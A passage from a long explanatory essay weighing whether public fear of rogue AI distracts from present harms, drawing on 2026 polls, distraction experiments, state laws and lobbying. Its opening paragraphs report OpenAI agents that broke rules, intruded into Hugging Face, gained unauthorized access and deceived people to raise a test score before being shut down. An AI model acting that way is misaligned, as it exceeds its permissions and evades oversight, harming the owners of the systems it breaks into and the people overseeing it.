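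People also regained control. Many of the agents stopped on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, and OpenAI later shut down the tests and isolated the model. This supports the argument by Richards and his colleagues that people would have many chances to step in before AI could cause a catastrophe. But OpenAI had missed several such chances since May, and more capable agents might leave people fewer.

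To cause human extinction, an AI system would have to do much more than the systems in these incidents did. It would have to keep control of computers, money and physical resources while people tried to take them back, and then use them to kill on an enormous scale. The agents at OpenAI lost their access within days, and their goal was a better score on a test. The incidents make it much more credible that a capable system will sometimes break rules, gain access and deceive to reach a goal. They provide hardly any evidence about whether a system could keep control of those resources or would use them to kill people.

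### How developers rate the risk

OpenAI calls the intrusion a "warning shot" and says today's models are capable enough to make loss-of-control incidents possible. It attributes the incident to a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The company paused some training of the models it intended to release, held back its largest planned training run, and began requiring that the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests. It applies stricter rules to its Astra models, which it thinks may have critical hacking abilities. It also began rewarding agents for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely.

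Anthropic is more hopeful, expressing "cautious optimism" that tighter controls on testing and further alignment work can overcome this type of risk. Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. A developer that blames a faulty test protects its model's reputation, while one that stresses how powerful its agents have become may impress customers. OpenAI's pauses are more persuasive than its wording because they delayed its research and cost it money.

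Some of the outside investigators are more worried. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Ajeya Cotra was one of the three people who examined the Hugging Face attack. Giving her personal view on Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". She is concerned about what later systems could do, which the records from July cannot settle. But the records show that a developer can watch the early signs of a problem for weeks without recognising it, even when the agents describe their plans plainly.

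## What do people fear about AI, and does one fear crowd out another?

Most Americans say they worry that AI could threaten human survival, but more fear what people will do with AI than what AI will do by itself. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll that Quinnipiac University released on 30 September, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

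This counts against the claim that people who worry about AI mainly fear a machine villain. Even the 33% probably includes some who don't have a villain in mind. Someone who had read about the attack on Hugging Face, for example, could fear autonomous agents without thinking they hate anybody. Still, a third of adults is a large group, so critics are right that fear of AI acting alone is common.

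A poll of 2,051 adults by CBS News and the research firm YouGov, conducted from 16 to 18 September, found the same order of concern about the two dangers. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

### Jobs, hacking and human control

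Most Americans also expect AI to take jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June and found that 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% thought advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of job opportunities. Both polls came before the July attack on Hugging Face, so these answers were not a reaction to the summer's news about rogue agents. However, people can expect job losses without fearing them, as a retired person might.

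In a poll published in October 2026, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans about several dangers in the same way, which allows a more direct comparison. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share who saw a "high risk" of each: 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% for greater economic inequality and 33% for human extinction. Extinction came last, but "high risk" is ambiguous. One person might call a 5% chance of extinction high, while another might use the word only for something more likely than not.

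The hacking figure is also hard to assign to one side of the argument. A criminal can use AI to break into a bank, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of rogue AI that steals passwords.

In the same poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans. In YouGov's September poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Berent traced the fear of robots to the way all people sort the world into objects and agents. That habit may contribute to the fear, but since everyone shares it, it cannot explain why Democrats report more fear than Republicans.

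The parties agree more about what the government should do. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% held this view. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. People who fear an AI uprising could support "human control", but so could people who want a person rather than a program to decide on their loans.

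Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about this poll, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said "People relate to that," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. He is only one person, but he shows that someone can fear rogue AI and still worry more about losing his job.

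### How the question changes the answer

Estimates of how many people fear for humanity depend heavily on how pollsters ask. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. In Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters chose from a list of 16 issues. AI was the first or second choice of 3%, about as many as chose drug abuse, while cost of living led with 46%.

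| What the poll asked | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% |
| Is there a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI? | ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | 33% |
| Is AI likely to cause human extinction? | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Is AI one of your top two issues? | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% |
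| Is AI one of your top two issues? | Puck, April 2026 | 3% |

These answers don't necessarily contradict each other. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance can be very concerned about it, truthfully call it unlikely, and still consider paying the rent a higher priority. People can also express concern about a single danger without weighing it against others, but they have to leave something out when asked about their priorities.

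The summer's incidents could explain some of the gap between 73% and 6%, because the two polls about priorities were taken before they happened. But voters in The Argument's poll answered both of its questions at the same time, so the incidents cannot explain the gap between 27% and 6%.

Jain adds that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did rank it. Since 6% put AI in their top two issues, about two-thirds of that group did not think AI was likely to wipe out humanity. The figures are rounded and the group is small, but this is strong evidence against the idea that fear of extinction explains most political concern about AI. However, "don't care" in Jain's title is unfair to the 25%, because voters could pick only two issues.

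People tend to rank AI below several other problems when polls don't first draw their attention to it. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on the risks of AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet when pollsters ask directly about losing control of AI, around 60% say they are concerned.

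Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 53% said more harm. Gallup (2026) offered a third option, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose, while 39% said more harm. The two questions differ in other ways, but many people who choose "more harm" when they have only two options may have mixed feelings.

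### Do polls ask about attention or spending?

None of these questions is about whether AI takes too much of people's time or money. CBS News (2026) came close in a poll of 13 to 15 May, when it asked what AI companies were trying to encourage people to use AI for. People could agree with any number of four aims. Replacing human workers and giving the companies more power each got 78%, scientific and medical advances got 71%, and making tasks easier got 68%. The list did not include keeping people on an app for longer or getting them to spend more.

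The nearest results concern dependence and relationships. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 52% worried about their children making friends with an AI and 69% about their children having a romantic relationship with one. Companion apps make money from these attachments, so the worries overlap with attention extraction. However, a parent may object to a child's romance with a chatbot even if the app is free and doesn't try to prolong the conversation when the child says goodbye.

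Polls that don't ask about feeds can't show that the public is unconcerned about them. Pollsters tend to ask about what is in the news, so critics could take the missing questions as a sign that feeds get too little attention. Many people may not think of a feed as AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that many people in their research named social media companies and their leaders as a problem, even though the research was about AI. To compare the two fears, a pollster would have to put compulsive scrolling, unwanted subscriptions and rogue AI in the same list.

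Polls show widespread distrust of the companies that make AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People who fear for humanity's survival seem quite able to distrust Silicon Valley too. This suggests that the idea of a machine villain has not done much to help companies escape blame, though its critics often complain that it does.

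### An experiment with frightening headlines

A poll can show that people hold two fears at once, but not whether one fear weakens the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, each for only one experiment, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced each sample for gender and political ideology. The first experiment, on 1 February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

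The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI's catastrophic risks, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

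Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used three measures:

- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The first study measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that their question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second study. The third study used all three measures.

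People were already more worried about AI's present harms than about catastrophe. In the third study, participants in every group rated present harms as more likely and AI as more capable of causing them. They gave the two kinds of risk similar scores for impact, which is odd if they took the question literally, since human extinction would be far worse than any number of biased hiring decisions. Perhaps they found extinction hard to imagine, or rated how much each outcome mattered to them.

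The table shows the effects of reading catastrophic headlines. The number in brackets is a p-value adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. It is roughly the chance of finding an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
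| Capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

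As expected, the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they also distracted people from present harms, the figures in the last four rows should be negative, but only one is. In the first study, catastrophic headlines even made people think AI more capable of causing present harms, perhaps because a frightening story about AI makes all of AI's dangers seem more believable.

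#### The result that does not fit

The exception is the second study, in which people who read catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Such a narrow miss doesn't rule out an effect, so critics who make the distraction claim can reasonably cite this result.

There are reasons not to rely on this result too heavily, however. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects existed, about three or four tests would have p-values below 0.05 by chance before any adjustment (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). The third study also found a small rise in the same rating, whereas the second had found a fall. The third study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so the true effect among its participants was probably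 between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, a range that does not include the second study's fall of 0.42.

But the third study did not repeat the second exactly. Half of the participants in the second study were British, while none in the third were. The second study also had participants rate one randomly chosen statement for each type of risk, while the third had them rate every statement. Catastrophic headlines may have had a different effect in Britain, and researchers could settle that cheaply with a new British sample.

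Even within the second study, the fall in impact came with a rise in likelihood. A crude way to combine them is:

*concern = likelihood × impact*

Suppose someone would have scored a present harm 7 for likelihood and 7 for impact, a product of 49. With the changes found in the second study, likelihood would rise to 7.36 and impact would fall to 6.58. The product would be about 48.4, so concern measured this way would hardly change. The rise in likelihood may have been due to chance, so this calculation does not explain away the fall in impact. But it shows why a lower impact score need not mean that people care less overall.

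#### How far the experiments reach

The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, which provide no consistent evidence of distraction but do not prove that it never happens. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present problems.

The distraction claim is about limited attention, since nobody can read every article or join every campaign. Ratings don't capture this limit because a participant can give every danger a 9. Rankings come closer to testing the claim because moving one item up moves another down. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in the first two studies, and for support for a petition on responsible AI development, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

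The exposure was also brief: five headlines take a minute or two to read, while the public debate lasts for years. By 2024 participants had already lived through the warnings of 2023, including the one-sentence statement on extinction, so the experiments measure the effect of five more headlines on people who had already heard the argument. If talk of extinction had distracted everybody in 2023, all four groups would have been equally distracted, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

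The results might also be different now. In 2024, a story about AI escaping human control was mostly a prediction, but by 2026 the agents had attacked a named company. A real event may hold people's attention longer than a forecast.

For the argument about feeds, the experiments' biggest gap is their choice of harms. Hoes and Gilardi discuss bias, misinformation, deepfake pornography and lost jobs, which are the harms Crawford and most critics in 2023 had in mind. The experiments are therefore a fair test of those critics' version of the claim. They are much weaker evidence about Tufekci's version, because someone could keep worrying about their job but forget that they meant to spend less time on Instagram. Freire and colleagues think the experiments count against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

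### Which messages move people to act

Talk of extinction is unlikely to crowd out people's other worries if it doesn't worry them. Trippenbach and colleagues tested how well different warnings about AI would persuade people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 and wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

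They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages drawn at random from the 18. The participant picked the most compelling and the least compelling of the four. Across the survey, each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). A simple version of the score is:

*score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown*

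A message scores zero if people choose it as best as often as they choose it as worst. Unlike ordinary ratings, this method doesn't let people call everything important.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. A single message pulled down the mental health average: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what’s even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have scored about zero. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can lower a theme's rank by several places, and the same could be true of existential risk. The paper's summary describes existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

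Internet search data support the same conclusion. Trippenbach and his colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the well-known warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides among people who had confided in chatbots.

The researchers have a stake in the answer because they want the public to demand stricter regulation of AI. But they also take existential risk seriously, so they have little reason to invent evidence that people ignore it. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children partly because the resulting laws might also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This reverses the distraction claim by treating concern about present harms as a way to get action on future ones.

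The test's scores are relative, so a theme can come last even if everybody finds it fairly persuasive. The test also measured what would move people to act, and a subject can fill the news without doing that. Heavy news coverage of extinction could still leave less room for stories about feeds. None of the six themes was about feeds or spending, and the survey took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face.

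### An experiment that would test the claim directly

To find out whether fear of rogue AI displaces concern about attention and money, researchers would have to measure concern about attention and money. They could send adults a short news story every day for a month and randomly assign them to one of four subjects. One group would read about rogue AI, including the incidents of 2026. A second would read about compulsive scrolling, subscription traps and scam advertisements, a third about floods, and a fourth about sport. At the end, everyone would answer the same questions about feeds and unwanted spending. The main result would be:

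*crowding out = (concern about feeds after flood stories) − (concern about feeds after rogue AI stories)*

The flood stories are included because any alarming news might distract people from feeds. If they did so as much as stories about rogue AI, there would be no special reason to complain about talk of rogue AI. Comparing the flood stories with the sport stories would show whether alarming news has this effect at all. The stories about feeds would test whether the questions can detect a change in concern. If a month of reading about scams and scrolling did not raise concern about them, the questions would be too insensitive, and a lack of change in the rogue AI group would not mean much.

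Researchers should also give participants something scarce to divide, such as $10 to keep or share among several charities, including one that campaigns for rules on feeds and one that works on keeping AI under control. Participants must be free to keep the money. If they had to give it all away, every extra dollar for AI control would come out of another charity's share, and the results would show crowding out whether or not anybody's concern had changed. With consent, the researchers could also record whether participants set time limits on their apps or cancelled subscriptions they no longer used, and repeat the measurements three months later.

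The experiment would need to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is:

*people per group ≈ 16 / (effect in standard deviations)²*

To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in total. For an effect of 0.05, they would need about 25,600 in total. They should decide in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter, so that a null result could count as evidence against the distraction claim and not just a lack of support for it.

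People who have not heard about rogue AI would be hard to find. In the September poll that The Straits Times reported, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of additional coverage, as Hoes and Gilardi's did, but over a month instead of a few minutes. To study the longer term, pollsters could ask the same question about feeds every month and check whether concern falls after each major AI incident. Other news, such as a big verdict against a social media company, could hide a fall in any single month. But if concern regularly fell after several incidents, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation.

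## Does talk of rogue AI draw laws, money and research away from present harms?

A survey respondent can give every danger a high score, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants could, but a legislative committee has to choose what to discuss on a given afternoon. Legislatures, newspapers and foundations may therefore face trade-offs that individuals do not. For a committee:

*hours for present AI harms = total hours − hours for rogue AI − hours for everything else*

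If a committee's time is limited, spending more of it on rogue AI leaves less for other subjects, but not necessarily for present harms. Suppose a committee sits for 100 hours a year and spends 10 of them on feeds and scams, 5 on rogue AI and 85 on other subjects. If it raises the time for rogue AI to 15 hours, the extra 10 could all come from feeds and scams, which would then get nothing, or from the other 85 hours, which would leave the time for feeds and scams unchanged.

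Whether talk of rogue AI draws resources away from present harms depends partly on how an institution divides its work. A technology reporter who spends a week on the Hugging Face attack has probably put off another technology story. The Federal Trade Commission could face a similar choice. It sued Amazon and Epic Games over unwanted payments, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports that it has begun investigating AI companions. It has also sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for information about safety incidents and privacy, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Congress could give the commission more money, but few people can audit a ranking system or test an AI agent, and training more takes years.

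### The argument in premises

Critics have mostly made the distraction claim in articles and interviews, without setting out its steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
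   - AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
   - Political leaders write bills about AI that does not exist yet.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Swoboda and his co-authors doubt both. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. His affiliation is a reason to check their examples carefully, but it doesn't make their reasoning wrong.

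They accept that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. They think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. This is probably right about 2023 but less convincing over a longer period, because worries about advanced AI helped to motivate the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products then attracted much of the investment.

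Swoboda and colleagues agree that executives are prominent in the debate, but point out that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They attribute this prominence to the executives' existing power and money, and add that tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their own industries while playing down the risks. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 gives critics a better example than they had when the paper came out. Infobae reports that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. The accord fits the pattern the critics describe, but it doesn't show that binding rules on feeds would have passed without it.

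The paper finds little evidence that companies steer debate towards future risks. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the image feature offline, which suggests that companies have to deal with present harms when those harms embarrass them. OpenAI employees alleged that year that their contracts stopped them from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to use those risks as a distraction would have little reason to silence people who talked about them. Swoboda and colleagues also think the tactic would be dangerous for a company, because frightened voters may demand more regulation of everything it sells.

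Their evidence about legislators comes mostly from California. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes as aimed largely at existential risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. He argued that SB 1047 focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller ones that could do as much damage. This is good evidence that one governor did not let distant risks crowd out present ones, but a year later he signed a different law on the most advanced models.

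Swoboda and colleagues answer the second premise by saying that attention is not always zero-sum, since concern about one danger of AI can lead people to notice others. They concede that some trade-offs are likely. For example, a developer that worries mainly about present harms might spend its budget on removing bias from training data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction. They conclude that the claim is "largely unsupported", which does not rule out some distraction.

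Their reconstruction omits the simplest route to distraction, in which a committee has one free afternoon and spends it on rogue AI. This version of the claim doesn't depend on hype, scheming companies or dominant executives. The best way to test it is to look at what institutions did when concern about extinction rose.

### Before and after the warnings of 2023

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence on this question from a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who compared policy, internet searches and funding before and after that spring's warnings. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to people who worry about existential risk than to those who focus on present harms.

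The policy evidence was mixed. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, although it came after months of talk about extinction. The UK's AI Safety Summit, held a few days later, gave more weight to catastrophe. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 as part of a push to remove limits on AI, so a general dislike of regulation ended the order's protections against present harms.

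Grunewald looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to organisations that work on present harms. In three cases, the same funder gave a grant to the same recipient in both 2021 and 2023, so the two grants can be compared directly. The table shows each grant divided by the number of years it covers.

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
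| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford to the DAIR Institute | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

All three rose, but Grunewald's list shows no successor to a grant of $500,000 a year that MacArthur gave the DAIR Institute in 2021. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so they may have made some of the decisions behind the 2023 figures before the warnings. These organisations work mainly on discrimination and the treatment of workers, so their budgets are weak evidence about research on feeds.

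Larger sums are harder to compare. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* says the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million in 2024 to work on existential risk from AI. In fact, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave the money in cryptocurrency in 2021, and the press reported the gift in 2024. The warnings of 2023 therefore cannot have prompted it. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years. Comparing one donor's gift to one organisation with a joint promise to many doesn't show how philanthropy as a whole divides its money. Buterin also might not have given the money to research on Instagram even if he had never heard of existential risk.

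#### Why a rising trend doesn't settle the matter

Grunewald found that Google searches for most of the present harms, and for the people and organisations that work on them, held steady or rose after the spring of 2023. That rules out a collapse of interest, but the distraction claim is about a different comparison:

*effect of the talk = (interest in present harms with the talk) − (interest in them without it)*

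Researchers can observe how much interest people take in a present harm, but not how much they would have taken without talk of rogue AI. If interest rose from 10 to 15 on some scale but would have risen to 20 without that talk, the talk reduced interest by 5 even though interest rose. This is a serious possibility because ChatGPT was making people more interested in almost everything about AI at the time.

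After concern about extinction rose, searches for copyright were 1.3 standard deviations higher than in the months before. But when Grunewald used a statistical model to allow for general interest in AI, each rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that nothing but interest in AI influences both kinds of search, which is unlikely, since a single lawsuit or product launch could affect both.

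A stronger test would compare American states, which take up subjects at different times. Researchers could find states whose legislatures began debating bills on advanced AI in a given year, count their bills on feeds, subscriptions and scams before and after, and compare the change with that in similar states that had not begun debating AI. If the first group fell behind, that would be much better evidence of distraction than a national trend. Counting hours of hearings as well as bills would help, because legislators can introduce a bill without spending much time on it.

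### What governance agendas leave out

Some researchers think the main damage is that present harms become less visible. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers on the harms and risks of large AI models and sorted them into 14 categories. It argues that the UK summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, in which seven rich countries and the EU discussed rules for advanced AI, prioritized speculative catastrophes over these documented harms. It calls the result a "visibility gap".

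The UK summit's programme supports their point, but the review measured what researchers had written about, not what governments discussed. It also can't show whether governments paid more attention to these harms before people began talking about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, much as climate summits discuss warming rather than the loss of local habitats. This reply answers complaints about a biased hiring tool better than complaints about feeds, because the largest feeds operate across most of the world and the summit's organisers could easily have treated recommendation systems as a global problem.

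Feeds are not prominent in the review either. A substantial share of the papers cover bias and discrimination, while few focus on people becoming too dependent on AI. Researchers who object to talk of extinction may therefore also neglect technology that extracts attention.

El Louadi comes closer to Tufekci's complaint. He argues that talk of existential risk distracts people from surveillance capitalism, the business of collecting personal data to predict and influence what people do. He suggests that people come to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting a future apocalypse. This would be a different kind of distraction, because it would happen even if legislators had unlimited time. If it were common, the frightening headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments should have made people care less about present harms, but they did not do so consistently.

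Critics also complain that people who focus on existential risk are better organised, recruit more successfully among students, and have placed sympathetic people in influential positions, as *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports. If so, they could draw expertise away from other problems even if every budget grew. Others dispute the imbalance, and settling the question would require counting how many students and staff went where and finding out what they would otherwise have worked on. The paper also finds that people on both sides support many of the same policies, such as requiring companies to assess the impact of their systems. An expert who learns to audit AI agents may be able to use some of those skills to audit a social media feed.

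For researchers who study feeds, a more immediate problem has been getting data. Twitter ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders follow how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Both decisions made it harder to study present harms, and neither depended on talk of rogue AI.

### Laws on both sides

Since 2024, American states have passed laws on feeds, companion chatbots and the most advanced AI models. The table shows six of these laws and what legislators were willing to require. The list is not complete, so the number of laws in each group doesn't matter.

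| Law | Signed | Subject | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | June 2024 | Feeds | Parental consent for addictive feeds and overnight notifications for under-18s |
| California, SB 976 | September 2024 | Feeds | Parental consent for addictive feeds for minors, and limits on notifications |
| Utah, HB 452 | March 2025 | Mental health chatbots | Disclosure that the chatbot is not human, privacy protection and limits on advertising |
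| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | Advanced AI | Published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents |
| California, SB 243 | October 2025 | Companion chatbots | Disclosure, procedures for suicidal users, and break reminders for minors |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | Advanced AI | Published safety frameworks and reports of incidents within 72 hours |

SB 53 was the first state law aimed at developers of the most advanced models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). California's Senate passed it by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, the companion-chatbot law. The same legislature dealt with both subjects in one session, which is strong evidence that one does not exclude the other.

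The laws on feeds are also stricter in that they change what a company may show a child by default. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it, SB 53 makes large developers write, publish and follow their own plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers still have a good deal of freedom to decide what their plans contain.

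Talk of rogue AI could still distract legislators in a weaker way, if they pass a law on present harms but make it less strict. An early version of SB 243 would have stopped companion chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals, one of the features that may make feeds hard to leave. Legislators removed that rule before the final vote. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he also vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots because he thought it might end up banning minors from using them altogether. His stated reason had nothing to do with rogue AI, and companies that sell chatbots had an obvious interest in a milder law.

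Court challenges are a clearer obstacle. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Meta and Google each filed a case against SB 976 that month. Meanwhile, enforcement has continued. The states sued Meta in 2023, the year of the extinction statement, and settled in 2026, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face became public.

Some bills now cover both AI and social media. Anthropic's lobbying report for the third quarter of 2026 lists AI provisions in the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that began as a response to social media. A committee can discuss feeds and chatbots together when it considers this bill, so attention to one need not reduce the time for the other.

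### Do companies promote distant fears to escape regulation?

A more cynical version of the distraction claim is that companies talk about extinction to look responsible and to keep regulators away from what they sell now. *AI and the falling sky* notes that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public debates about the ethics of their own products. If the cynical version is right, we would expect the companies with the most to lose from rules on feeds to talk most about extinction, and we would expect companies to welcome laws about distant risks in place of laws about present ones.

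Meta has more to lose from rules on feeds than almost any other company, yet Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions, Swoboda and colleagues report. Critics of rogue AI talk make the same argument, but Clegg was speaking for the company that runs the largest advertising-funded feeds. Meta also develops AI models, so it had reason to play down fears that might lead to limits on them. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it shows that a company can use either side of this debate to protect itself.

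AI companies' investors and executives have also opposed some laws about distant risks. Leading the Future, a political fund that generally opposes AI regulation, had raised over $100 million by November 2025. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Lau and colleagues report that its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Funding this campaign would make little sense if Brockman wanted laws on catastrophic risk to replace laws on present harms.

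Anthropic fits the cynical account a little better, because it warns of catastrophe and publicly supported SB 53. It may have wanted to burden competitors, but the law spares small rivals because it applies only to large developers above a revenue threshold. It may also have supported the law because it had already published a safety framework and could comply cheaply, or because it believes its warnings. Its support is consistent with all of these motives.

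#### What lobbying records show

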